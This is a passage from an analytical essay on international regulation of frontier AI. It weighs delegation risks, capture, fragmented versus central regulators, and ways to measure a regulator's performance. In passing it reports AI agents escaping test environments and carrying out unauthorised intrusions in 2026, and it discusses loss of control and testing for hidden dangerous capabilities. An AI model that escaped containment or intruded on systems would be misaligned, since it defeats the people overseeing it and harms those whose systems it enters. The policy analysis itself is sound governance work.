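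A state can manage bias alone, even when the software comes from abroad. If a Kenyan bank uses an American model that treats applicants unfairly, Kenya can regulate the bank. National regulation also lets countries set different standards. Roberts and colleagues note that every G20 member endorses fairness in AI, but the EU bans some uses of facial recognition and China permits recognition by ethnicity in the name of social stability. A common regulator would have to choose one standard or adopt a rule vague enough to fit both.

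The IPS Journal essay objects that the Security Council ignored AI's effects on work and inequality, which it says are already hurting people and can be as serious as losing control of agents. They may be that serious, but a government can retrain workers or pay unemployment benefits even if its neighbours do not. Taxing the companies that profit is harder, because profits move to wherever the tax is lowest, so a state can gain by taxing less than its neighbours.

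Fraud and disinformation fall between the risks a state can manage alone and those it cannot. Mail & Guardian argues that African countries, which mostly use frontier models rather than develop them, may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. These countries have a strong claim to a voice in setting standards and to help with building their own regulators, but that does not yet justify a supranational body with power to license developers.

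National regulators already cover many specific uses of AI. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (EIN Presswire, 2025), a press release from the campaign group Australians for AI Safety, describes a 2025 Australian survey of 64 experts. The survey's lead author, Greg Sadler, said that nobody disputed the medicines regulator's role in medical devices or the aviation regulator's in aircraft, but he saw a gap in the regulation of general-purpose models. Of the experts, 86% thought government measures against the misuse of open-weight models were inadequate, and 80% thought the same of measures against unauthorised actions by agents. Because the release comes from a campaign group, the sample may lean towards people who are worried about AI. The finding that Australian measures were inadequate also supports better Australian measures at least as much as it supports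 an international body.

That leaves biological misuse and loss of control as the strongest candidates for a supranational regulator. To address misuse, the regulator would need nearly every state that hosts a capable developer to join, and models would have to be tested before their weights become public. A few member states might be enough for now to address loss of control, provided that each can check what the others are training.

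## Objections to giving an international body power over AI

Biological misuse and loss of control may justify a supranational regulator, but it can also do harm. It might serve the interests of its own staff, the companies it oversees or a few powerful governments. It might also make an honest mistake that no other authority could correct.

### Why states delegate, and how agents drift

Much of the research on these dangers uses principal-agent theory, which political scientists borrowed largely from economics. A principal, such as a group of states, grants power to an agent, such as an inspectorate, whose aims and information may differ from its own. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, counts this as delegation only if the grant is limited in time or scope and the principal can revoke it. By this definition, a regulator that states could no longer control would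 no longer be their agent.

States accept the risk of delegating power to international bodies because those bodies are useful. The first benefit Bradley and Kelley (2008) discuss in *The Concept of International Delegation* is expertise. A body that does the same job for many countries learns things that none of them could learn alone, as Interpol does about trafficking. Delegation also makes promises more credible, because a state that might want to cheat is easier to trust when an outsider is watching. This may be the main attraction for frontier AI, since a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to admit American inspectors but might admit international ones.

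States commonly delegate authority through international agreements. Koremenos studied a large set of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half delegate some authority, most often to settle disputes. An AI regulator's power to inspect or license some of the world's most valuable companies would be new.

Hawkins and colleagues call an agent's unwanted independent action "agency slack" and divide it into shirking and slippage. Shirking is making too little effort, like an inspector who avoids the difficult sites. Slippage happens when an agent shifts policy towards its own preferences. For example, a body set up to test models for biological dangers would slip if it began ruling on their political bias.

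It can be hard to tell slippage from an agent doing its job. In the late 1960s the United States let the International Court of Justice decide disputes under a convention on consular relations. Most of the convention concerns matters such as consular immunity, but from the late 1990s the court used a clause about notifying arrested foreigners to decide cases on American death-penalty procedure. The United States withdrew from the arrangement in 2005. The clause had been in the convention from the start, however, so the court could fairly say it was doing its job.

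In *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) studied 16 UN institutions to find out when organisations act in ways their members don't want. This slack is difficult to observe, so they inferred it from cases where states hired an outside evaluator, set up a monitoring committee, or cut budgets or staff in response. Slack was associated with two combinations of features. The first was staffing rules that favoured the organisation over its members, together with wide access for outsiders. The second was similar staffing rules, extensive powers and a vague mandate. An AI regulator would have the first combination almost by design, since it would need independent staff who talk to companies all the time.

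The measure is rough, as Heldt and colleagues acknowledge, because governments also cut budgets for reasons unrelated to slack. In one of their examples, UNESCO admitted Palestine as a full member in 2011, and the United States treated this as slippage by the secretariat, stopped paying its contribution and formally left in 2019. But Russia and African and Arab states had supported the admission, so UNESCO was doing what many of its principals wanted.

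*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) usefully distinguishes delegation, in which states hand a task to an agent, from pooling, in which they decide collectively and put their national vetoes at stake. Closer supervision of the international body's staff may reassure a government that worries about delegation, but it doesn't help one that expects to be outvoted.

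### When the staff mean well

An organisation can also defeat its own purpose without any conflict of interest. Such failures, known as organisational pathologies, come from the same features that make bureaucracies useful, such as fixed rules and specialised staff.

One objection is that an international body can start to treat its procedures as goals. The UN has often treated an election as proof that a peace operation succeeded, even when its own officials thought the vote premature. In Bosnia, elections ratified the ethnic separation that outside powers had intervened to prevent. Another objection is that such a body may apply the same remedy everywhere. In the Asian financial crises of the 1990s, the International Monetary Fund prescribed roughly the same budget cuts and high interest rates as in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not been overspending. It later admitted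 that this had made matters worse. Small exceptions to rules can also accumulate until nobody remembers that they were exceptions, as happened with safety rules before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

An international AI regulator that bases its rules on the computing power used in training might keep doing so after developers had learned to build equally capable models with far less. An evaluator might approve one model with a marginal result, then use that result as the standard for the next. Tighter control by member states would not help much, since officials who follow the rulebook appear obedient. A better remedy is regular outside feedback, including tests that the regulator can fail.

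National bodies can have these problems too. Hawkins and colleagues conclude from their case studies that delegation between states is not inherently harder to design well than delegation within a state. This weakens any argument that international regulators are bound to escape their member states' control, but it doesn't show that they will be run well, since some national regulators are run badly.

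### Concentrated power and global tyranny

People with very different politics share part of Trump's fear of a "globalist scheme". Altman warned about power becoming concentrated in a person, company or country, but his warning could also apply to an international regulator.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) counts political power among the advantages of a central body, but its main example also shows why people fear that power. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. The organisation gained power well beyond trade without anyone amending its mandate.

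The best reply to the fear of tyranny is that an international body is unlikely to become a tyrant when it depends on its members for almost everything, including money and enforcement. The Security Council can authorise military action, but governments supply the troops. When the United States wanted reforms at the UN in the 1990s, it stopped paying its dues.

AI might weaken this reply, because a body that ran the world's only frontier laboratory, or could switch off advanced chips remotely, would have power that did not depend on anyone's troops. The danger therefore comes mostly from letting a regulator operate such technology itself. A licensing body can still do harm by refusing licences to its enemies, but it has no model of its own to use. An auditor of national regulators has even less power, so the tyranny objection hardly applies to it.

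Power may also become concentrated without an international regulator. If two or three companies pull far ahead in AI, someone will hold a great deal of power with or without one, and the question is who can restrain them.

### Capture by companies or powerful states

Roberts and colleagues expect an AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate to be at greater risk of capture than the original, because large technology companies have a strong commercial interest in shaping the rules. They think that the companies were already shifting attention from present harms to speculative ones in 2023. That criticism is harder to defend after the intrusions of 2026, some of which the companies had to admit. But a company that is right about a danger may still want rules that its competitors cannot afford to follow.

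Cihon and colleagues add that a central body may be easier to capture, since lobbyists need to influence only one institution. They also point out that having many forums favours actors who can afford to send people to all of them, which small countries and charities seldom can.

Powerful states also gain when authority is split among several international bodies. When poorer countries wanted the UN's trade and development conference to deal with intellectual property, richer countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite the poorer countries' protests. The United States has backed most successful moves of this kind. Opposing a central AI body may therefore fail to protect weaker countries from Washington.

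Voluntary partnerships with industry have not avoided the problem. In 2020, the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies helped found, after concluding that the organisation had failed to influence its corporate members.

Public funding, limits on staff moving to and from the companies, and published test results would help a regulator resist the companies' influence. But most of the people who can evaluate a frontier model work for firms that build one, and much of the evidence is on those firms' servers. Even a regulator with strict conflict-of-interest rules could therefore be limited to the information the companies give it.

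### Distance from voters

Kratsios's appeal to national lawmakers echoes a complaint that Europeans have made for decades about the EU's "democratic deficit". French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution in 2005.

National parliaments, however, already leave many such decisions to unelected officials. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) is mainly about giving governance tasks to AI systems, but it also describes how American law restrains agencies that know more than the legislators who created them. Congress must give the agency a guiding principle and be very explicit about questions of major importance. The agency must invite comments from the people affected and give its real reasons. Judges can check that it did so even when they cannot judge the science.

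No single legislature could change an international regulator's mandate. American legislators who dislike what an agency is doing can pass a law to change its mandate, but changing a treaty means persuading many governments. A voter who objects to the regulator must first change a national government, which may then have only one vote among dozens. American judges may also resist giving power to an international body. In 2006 a federal appeals court read one such delegation as non-binding, to avoid what it saw as constitutional problems.

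Public comment may also attract fewer members of the public than its supporters hope. Roberts and colleagues cite research on financial rules which found that the more technical a proposal is, the less civil society groups mobilise against it. Rules for evaluating frontier models are highly technical, so companies could write most of the comments.

Bradley and Kelley answer the sovereignty objection differently. They argue that making binding agreements is part of what sovereign states do, and that an agreement can give a state more control over what crosses its borders. Australia might well have more say over unreleased American models through an inspectorate it helped to create than through its parliament alone. This argument will naturally appeal more to the Australian government than to the American one.

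### One central body or several

Cihon and colleagues compare central and fragmented governance by looking at how international institutions have fared in other fields. Two of their six considerations favour a central body, two favour several bodies, and two depend on the design.

| Consideration | Which it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | The WTO, whose trade rules influence other treaties |
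| Cost and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements with separate meetings and reports |
| Speed and ability to adapt | Several bodies | The Kyoto climate protocol: three years to negotiate, eight more to enter into force |
| Wide membership or strict rules | Several bodies | The Paris climate agreement, with weak duties so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping (choosing the most convenient organisation) | Depends | Intellectual property, which richer states moved to friendlier forums |
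| Coordination | Depends | Separate trade treaties that merged into the WTO, but over decades |

One objection is that international agreements take too long to reach. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues add that negotiations over new technologies go worst when a few states have much more at stake, or know much more, than the rest. Both are true of AI. Kyoto took eleven years, which is a very long time in this field, since OpenAI did not exist eleven years before the Bridgetown summit.

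A regulator is slow to create, but once it exists it can act faster if it has the power to update its technical rules without reopening the treaty. The more freely it can do so, the more room there is for slippage. Fragmented regulation can also be slow to correct problems. From 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction.

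Cihon and colleagues worry most that a central body will be badly designed and that nobody will be able to replace it. A weak global agency might block better proposals, and a spectacular failure could discredit the next attempt. They recommended first watching whether existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps on their own. Six years later, the governments behind the Nordic call were still asking for someone to set standards and enable verification, which suggests that existing bodies have not filled the gaps well.

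Several regulators can also try different rules and learn from the results. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil makes a related argument that the UN should build on its existing agencies, because autonomous weapons, surveillance and economic development pose different problems and states do not agree on what the long-term risks are. The General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, was non-binding, yet five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it and eight, including China, abstained. However, Nabil is criticizing an agency without a specific mandate, and much of his criticism would not apply to a body that only tested frontier models.

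Experiments with different national rules are most useful when a failure is small and other countries can learn from it in time, as with privacy rules. But a lax rule in one country that lets a developer publish instructions for a pathogen puts people everywhere at risk.

### How five regulators make mistakes

The value of having several regulators depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose, using invented figures, that five regulators examine each new model, and each misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 20% of useful ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a given dangerous model is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, and the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

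| Approval needed for worldwide release | Dangerous model released | Useful model blocked | Dangerous model released, if half the cases turn on a shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global regulator | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% | 10% |
| At least three of the five | 5.8% | 5.8% | 13% |
| Any one of the five | 67% | 0.03% | 44% |

Cihon and colleagues observe that a fragmented system fails only if all its parts fail at once. That is true when any regulator can stop a model everywhere, or when harm stays in the country that made the mistake. Open-weight models are closer to the opposite case, where one regulator's mistake affects every country. If five countries regulate independently and one allows publication, people in the other four can download the model, so five regulators do much worse than one. Differences between regulators protect against a shared mistake, but they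 also give a developer five chances to find a lenient regulator.

A worldwide veto for each regulator has the opposite fault, since it blocks two useful models in three. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, requiring all five regulators to approve a model is better than requiring three only if releasing a dangerous model does over a thousand times as much harm as blocking a useful one. A model that could help start a pandemic may well meet that condition, but one that might break into an old statistics portal would not.

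The last column shows the risk when the five regulators are less independent than they look because they rely on the same test in half of all cases. In those cases, either all of them err or none does. The risk under the strictest rule rises from 0.03% to 10%. If they shared a test in only one case in ten, it would still be 2%, about sixty times the figure for independent regulators. If they always used the same test, they would in effect be a single regulator, and the risk would be 20% under every rule. False rejections follow the same pattern in reverse.

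This complicates the case for the common evaluation methods that the Paris Call and Guterres both advocate. Shared methods save money and let countries compare results, but they also lead countries to miss the same risks. Countries could agree on what a test must measure and still have separate teams design the tests.

A central body may also make fewer errors than each national regulator, because it can pool scarce specialists. If pooling cut its miss rate from 20% to 5%, it would slightly outperform a majority vote of five independent regulators that each miss 20%. The choice between one body and several therefore depends on whether expertise or independence is scarcer. Both are scarce in AI, and a single body with several rival testing teams might provide some of each.

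### Rules that bind only the willing

International agreements seldom combine strict duties with many members. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement prioritized membership, keeping its legal obligations few so that an American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States left anyway. A strict AI treaty would have the reverse problem, because the countries that find it easiest to sign would be those with nothing to inspect. Bradley and Kelley give an example from nuclear energy: the Dominican Republic accepts in theory the same restrictions as Iran but gives up nothing it wanted.

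Research is divided on how much states can disagree and still delegate power to an international body. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* (Awad and Riquelme, 2024) presents a mathematical model of states that send costly signals about their preferences. Each state is tempted to misrepresent what it wants in order to pull the common policy its way, so states delegate only if their aims are close and they are fairly sure of one another's preferences. This describes the United States and China poorly. Koremenos, however, finds that agreements give more power to outside courts and tribunals when the parties are more numerous and more varied, and when enforcement is hard. Both results can be true because her data include only agreements that states actually concluded, which leaves out governments too far apart to sign anything.

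A body without the leading states could still provide tests and common standards for other countries, but as a regulator of frontier AI it would have authority over countries that mostly do not build any. Cihon and colleagues suggest splitting a subject into separate treaties, so that a major power can accept some and refuse others. Governments that would never accept licensing might accept a ban on AI helping people make biological weapons.

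### Limits on the power

Treaty drafters can answer several of these objections by limiting what they delegate, though each limit has a drawback. The most obvious limit is a narrow mandate. The Security Council's powers are extensive partly because "threat to the peace" is such a broad phrase. A regulator that may test only models above a stated threshold, and only for biological misuse and loss of control, has much less room to depart from its purpose or dominate states. But the threshold will go out of date, so someone must have the authority to change it.

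A sunset clause ends the body's powers after a fixed period unless members renew them. This works well for removing outdated rules, but a state that wants the regulator gone only has to wait for its powers to expire. American administrations weakened the WTO's appeals body in a similar way, by blocking the appointment of judges. Renewal by majority vote would make such obstruction harder, but the majority could then overrule members who object.

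Powers can also be split, so that one body tests models, another decides on licences and a third hears appeals. This makes both tyranny and capture harder, since an abuser would need control of all three. If each body can stop a release, however, the system moves closer to the second row of the table, missing fewer dangers but blocking more useful models. Review by judges or outside experts also causes delay, so a regulator could be allowed to halt a training run for, say, thirty days before anyone hears the appeal, provided it gives its reasons at once.

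A state's right to leave does more than any other safeguard to answer the fear of tyranny, and it gives voters a last resort. But it also weakens the regulator. States delegate power partly to make their promises credible, and rivals have little reason to trust a promise that a state can drop without notice. Requiring a year's notice, with inspections continuing until the state leaves, would at least give other states time to react.

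Funding also involves a conflict between independence and accountability. Control of the budget keeps a regulator answerable to its members, but mostly to the richest. When Iran and the United States set up a tribunal to settle their claims against each other, they paid for it in advance so that neither could interfere. An AI regulator could also receive several years' funding in advance, but this would protect it from pressure even when a government's complaint was justified.

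With these limits in place, the tyranny objection is much weaker against a body that inspects or licenses, though not against one that runs frontier models itself. How slowly the body acts and how much experimentation is lost depend on its design. It is still distant from voters, but less so. Capture is harder to prevent, because a treaty cannot create people who understand frontier models and have no obligations to the companies. Easy exit might make countries more willing to join, but Kratsios objects to where international governance could lead as much as to any particular term, so better drafting alone will probably not persuade the United States to join.

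## How a regulator's performance and accountability are measured

Limits on a regulator's power are of little use if nobody can tell whether it is doing its job. A government deciding whether to renew the mandate, for example, needs evidence that the regulator has made AI safer, and the regulator's own annual report is not enough.

Official texts on AI offer little help in measuring a regulator's performance. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 documents that EU bodies, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand, software searched all 13 for recurring topics, and the team sorted the resulting 157 concepts into ten themes. These include robust and explainable systems, economic benefits, damage to democracy and ways of governing AI.

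The themes define success for AI but don't define it for AI's regulators. Golpayegani and colleagues also found that the institutions share words such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" but often mean different things by them. A regulator with a mandate to make AI trustworthy could therefore succeed by one institution's definition and fail by another's.

### Output, outcome and impact

Suppose an AI regulator publishes a standard for testing models. The standard is an output, something the regulator produces. If developers then test more carefully, that change in behaviour is an outcome. The impact is the harm that the better testing prevents. Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2015), in *The Performance of International Organizations*, give the example of a resolution to protect an endangered species, where the output is the resolution, the outcome is its implementation, and the impact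 is the effect on the number of animals.

Tallberg and colleagues prefer to start with output because it is the easiest to attribute to the organisation. An organisation controls what it adopts, but weak national administrations or an economic crisis can disrupt implementation of its decisions. Output also comes first in the causal chain, since a regulator that adopts no rules is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues later used output to study why some organisations decide efficiently while others are deadlocked, in *Decision-making in international organizations* (2021).

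Output is less useful for judging whether a busy regulator is doing any good. Tallberg and colleagues suggest weighting the number of decisions by, among other things, the length of the text, and an AI regulator could score well on that measure by writing long rules. Compliance rates, a common measure of outcome, have a related weakness, because nearly everyone will comply with a regulator that asks for very little.

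Gutner and Thompson (2010), in *The politics of IO performance*, would judge an international organisation by what it can control. They would assess the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization on whether it collects catch data efficiently, not on whether fish stocks shrink. They think it makes sense to judge an organisation by whether it solves the underlying problem when it is fairly autonomous, has the main role in its field and faces a problem with a measurable solution. A new AI regulator would probably meet none of these conditions, so it would be fairer to judge it at first on narrower tasks, such as finding flaws in models. Even then, a regulator could do its tasks well and achieve little if they were the wrong ones.

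Governments will also disagree about what counts as good performance. Gutner and Thompson call this the "eye of the beholder" problem. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval, some people concluded that the Council was irrelevant and others that it was working properly. The United States might judge an AI regulator by how quickly it approves American models, and Barbados by how quickly it hears about a hacked bank. Members can reduce the problem by agreeing on the objectives, the indicators and the assessment period before they see any results.

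A regulator also judges its own performance, and its staff have an interest in favourable evaluations. Managers prefer to measure whatever is easy to measure. *Shifting from Output to Outcome* (Rajala, Laihonen and Vakkuri, 2017) reviews several arguments that encourage politicians and public managers to keep measuring outputs instead of outcomes. An AI regulator could easily report how many models it had tested each year without finding out how many dangerous ones it had missed.

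A poor score, even if accurate, does not identify who is to blame. Lall (2017), in *Beyond institutional design*, argues that the main obstacle to good performance is states that use international organisations for narrow national ends, whereas principal-agent theorists tend to suspect the staff. He combined official government evaluations with his own survey of the organisations' staff, and concluded that organisations perform better when they have more autonomy from states in practice. This autonomy comes from alliances with other actors, such as subnational groups, and from work so technical that governments struggle to interfere. Formal rules cannot guarantee it.

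Frontier AI is technical enough, but Lall's data compare organisations at a single point in time, which makes it hard to tell whether autonomy improves performance or whether governments leave successful organisations alone. His ratings are also the opinions of governments and officials who may have their own reasons to praise or criticise.

A regulator should be able to link what it does to a specific improvement. *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (The Regulatory Review, 2014) reports that the OECD has urged governments to do this for their own rule-making. Many governments already consult the public and estimate the effects of new rules, but they seldom check which of these procedures lower the cost of regulation or increase its benefits. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who contributed to the OECD's work, has long distinguished what a regulator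 does from the changes it causes.

The European Commission evaluates EU laws against five criteria, which would suit an international AI regulator with little adjustment:

| Criterion | General question | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Did the measure achieve its objectives? | Do developers find dangerous capabilities before release? |
| Efficiency | Were the results worth the cost? | How much do testing and delay cost for each serious flaw found? |
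| Relevance | Do the objectives still match the need? | Does the threshold still cover the most capable models? |
| Coherence | Does the measure fit with other rules? | Do developers face contradictory duties in different countries? |
| EU added value | Did common action achieve more than states could alone? | Does the regulator find anything that national bodies would have missed? |

Most regulators could use the first four criteria. Added value matters particularly for a supranational regulator, which could be effective, cheap and up to date yet do only what Australia or the EU could have done alone.

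### What would have happened anyway

Impact is the observed result minus the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the regulator. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators estimate it, usually from states or companies the regulator does not cover.

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers in member states had 20 serious incidents in the year before a regulator began work and 12 in the year after, while developers elsewhere went from 20 to 16. The change elsewhere suggests that member states would have had four fewer incidents even without the regulator, perhaps because the whole industry had learned to build safer systems. The regulator's estimated impact is therefore four fewer incidents, not the full eight. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the regulator.

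When no single country is a good comparison, an evaluator can build a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of countries whose past closely matches that of the country under study. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* applied this method to child mortality and vaccination rates, apparently for the first time with any human rights treaty. It notes that earlier findings on such treaties varied with the method of analysis. Simmons, for example, used a different technique on the same convention and found a weak benefit for measles vaccination but no significant effect on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

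States often join an agreement in different years, which also helps evaluators measure its effect. If one state joins in 2028, another in 2030 and a third in 2032, evaluators can compare the first with the other two in 2029, and the second with the third in 2031. A single worldwide event, such as the release of a safer generation of models, could not easily explain a drop in incidents after each state joined. Evaluators should compare new members with states that have not yet joined rather than with older members, because the effects on older members may still be growing.

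All these methods are poorly suited to frontier AI because there are few developers, and each sells much the same model everywhere. If the companies in the example responded to the regulator by making their models safer worldwide, incidents would fall to 12 in both groups. The comparison would then show no impact, although the regulator had prevented four incidents in each group. States also choose whether to join, and those that find the rules easy to follow may join first, so their good results would partly reflect differences that existed before they joined.

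Gutner and Thompson mention that the counterfactual can also be used to measure how close a regime comes to the best possible result. In the earlier five-state example, an agreement among four states would score nearly 80%. A real regulator could not calculate this score because nobody knows the true figures for AI.

### What the evidence on treaties shows

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to find out whether international agreements work. Over ten years, the researchers searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimate the effects of treaties between more than two countries. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*. Those 82 yielded 199 estimates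 covering 53 treaties.

The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade even had two of the largest beneficial effects on social and civil liberties, by reducing child labour and making migration to new member countries easier.

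Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This counts against the Nordic call, which proposes verification without penalties. Macron's idea of tying market access to safety commitments looks better, because it resembles the trade agreements that worked.

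Treaties also had larger effects when countries negotiated them through economic organisations, such as the OECD, than through UN agencies. Larger negotiating forums tended to produce weaker results, though the evidence was only suggestive. Poirier and Hoffman think consensus among many countries may weaken the text. If so, the UN's wide membership could be a disadvantage for Guterres's framework.

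Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders reports that treaties had much smaller effects at ratification than at signing, and none when they entered into force. The researchers suspect that negotiating and signing change governments' behaviour through social pressure. However, governments may also sign treaties when they have already begun to reform, in which case the changes attributed to the treaty would have happened anyway.

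Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that the review's Z-statistics combine the size of an effect with the precision of the estimate, so effects of very different sizes can have the same Z. An effect of 2 points with a standard error of 1 has a Z of 2, and so does an effect of 20 points with a standard error of 10. Some treaties may also have worked well even if the average is close to zero, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied some treaties rigorously enough to show a benefit. Successful treaties can be especially hard to study. Every UN member joined the agreement to protect the ozone layer, which most people consider a success, so there are no outsiders left for comparison.

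The review's most alarming finding has the same problem. Poirier and Hoffman report that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had more harmful effects than any other treaty in the review, including an increase in child labour. Almost every country has ratified the convention, most of them within a few years of one another, so what would have happened without it is very uncertain.

The finding about enforcement also deserves some caution. The team said in its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare treaties by enforcement, so the result is less likely to be a fluke from trying many comparisons. But the plan counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, and Poirier and Hoffman's examples are much tougher. States may also accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. Adding fines to a treaty that states want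 to break might achieve little, or might lead them to refuse to sign.

The review is good evidence against assuming that a treaty works because many states have signed it. It is weaker evidence about treaties between rivals that fear falling behind, because the average human rights treaty doesn't involve that kind of competition. Verification alone may be enough to make a treaty between such rivals work.

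### Why a quiet decade proves little

For decades, whether a catastrophe happens is a nearly useless measure of an AI regulator, though it is the most obvious one. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p*, and years are independent, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly chances above about 26%.

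| Years without a catastrophe | Yearly rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 100 | Above 3.0% |
| 300 | Above 1.0% |

After the first few rows, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of years. Showing that the rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 quiet years at a constant rate. The rate will not stay constant, because the models of 2036 will be very different from those of 2026.

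If a regulator persuades all five states in the example to act, the yearly risk of a catastrophe falls from 9.6% to 1.0%, and the chance of a decade without one rises from 36% to 90%. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the regulator had fully succeeded or achieved nothing should, after a decade without a catastrophe, be only 71% confident that it had succeeded. Even if the regulator fully succeeds, there is a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe in its first decade, after which most people would call it a failure.

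### Near misses and other substitutes

Near misses, in which a safeguard fails but causes little harm, are far more common than catastrophes. If AI agents escaped from test environments 50 times a year, and one escape in 5,000 led to a catastrophe, the yearly risk of a catastrophe from escapes would be about 1%. Halving the number of escapes would halve that risk. Nobody knows the real proportion of escapes that would lead to a catastrophe, but a regulator can still learn something from the trend in escapes. The trend would be misleading if developers prevented only the harmless escapes, so the regulator should also record how far each one went.

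Time to report is easier to measure. A regulator should record separately how long a developer takes to notice an incident and how long it then takes to report the incident, because a deadline can shorten only the second delay, as in the Medicare breach. Average reporting times can mislead because they leave out undiscovered incidents. When a company searches its old records, as OpenAI did in 2026, the average delay rises even though the company is becoming more open. Grouping incidents by the year they happened, rather than the year the company reported them, makes this effect easier to see.

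Detection tests measure the regulator's own skill at finding dangerous capabilities. An outside team could hide a dangerous capability in 20 models, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many the regulator's evaluators catch. Catching all 20 would rule out a miss rate above 14% at 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 5% would take 59 successes in a row, which a laboratory could test in months. By the same arithmetic, showing that the annual risk of catastrophe is below 5% would take 59 years without one. Nuclear inspectors use related calculations to decide how many items to sample. The ordinary models are needed to measure false alarms, since an evaluator that rejected every model would never miss a dangerous one. The main weakness of these tests is that planted capabilities may be easier to find than real ones.

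Finding a flaw is only useful if somebody fixes it, so a regulator can be judged partly by the correction rate, which is the share of known flaws that developers repair by a deadline, ideally confirmed by a second test. The rate should account for severity, because a developer that fixes 90 of 100 flaws has not done well if the other ten let an agent escape. Audit scores in aviation and readiness scores in public health can be similarly misleading if they count procedures that are written down but not followed.

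### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Incident counts are harder to interpret than the other measures. If reports rise from 40 to 60 a year, AI may have become more dangerous, or companies may be reporting incidents more honestly. A regulator with two separate lists of incidents can tell the difference using capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count wild animals.

Suppose firms report 40 incidents in a year, independent evaluators find 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The firms reported 12 of the evaluators' 30, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 40 reports are 40% of the total, so about 100 incidents took place:

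estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither list. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small, and a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 65 to 130 for the total.

Suppose that the next year firms report 60 incidents, evaluators find 45, and 27 appear on both lists. The estimated total is still 100, but the lists now contain 78 different incidents. Reports rose by half because detection improved, and AI was no more dangerous than before. A regulator that only counted reports might have concluded that AI had become more dangerous.

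The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. But both firms and evaluators will notice conspicuous incidents more easily. If 50 of the 100 incidents are conspicuous and 50 are well hidden, firms might report 70% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the hidden ones, or 40 in total. Evaluators might find 50% and 10%, or 30 in total. The expected overlap is then 18 instead of 12, and the estimate falls to 67, a third below the true number.

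The estimate can also be too high. If evaluators deliberately look for incidents that firms have not reported, the overlap shrinks. With an overlap of six, the estimate would be 200. The method also needs a common definition of an incident and enough detail to recognise the same one on both lists. A third list, perhaps from victims, would help show whether the other two are independent. The method cannot estimate the number of incidents that no one is able to detect.

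In 2026, nearly everything known about the intrusions by OpenAI's agents came from the company's search of its own records, so there was little to compare its findings with. A moderator's discovery of the hijacked German wiki was, in effect, the first entry on a second list, of intrusions noticed by people outside the company. An international body could collect such reports from many countries without any power over companies, but it would also need the companies' own lists to make the comparison.

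### Who can question the regulator

Evaluators need to measure performance and accountability separately, because a regulator can have one without the other. For example, it might catch every dangerous model but refuse to explain its decisions. *How effective and accountable are international development organizations?* (Lall, 2023) has separate datasets for performance ratings and accountability mechanisms.

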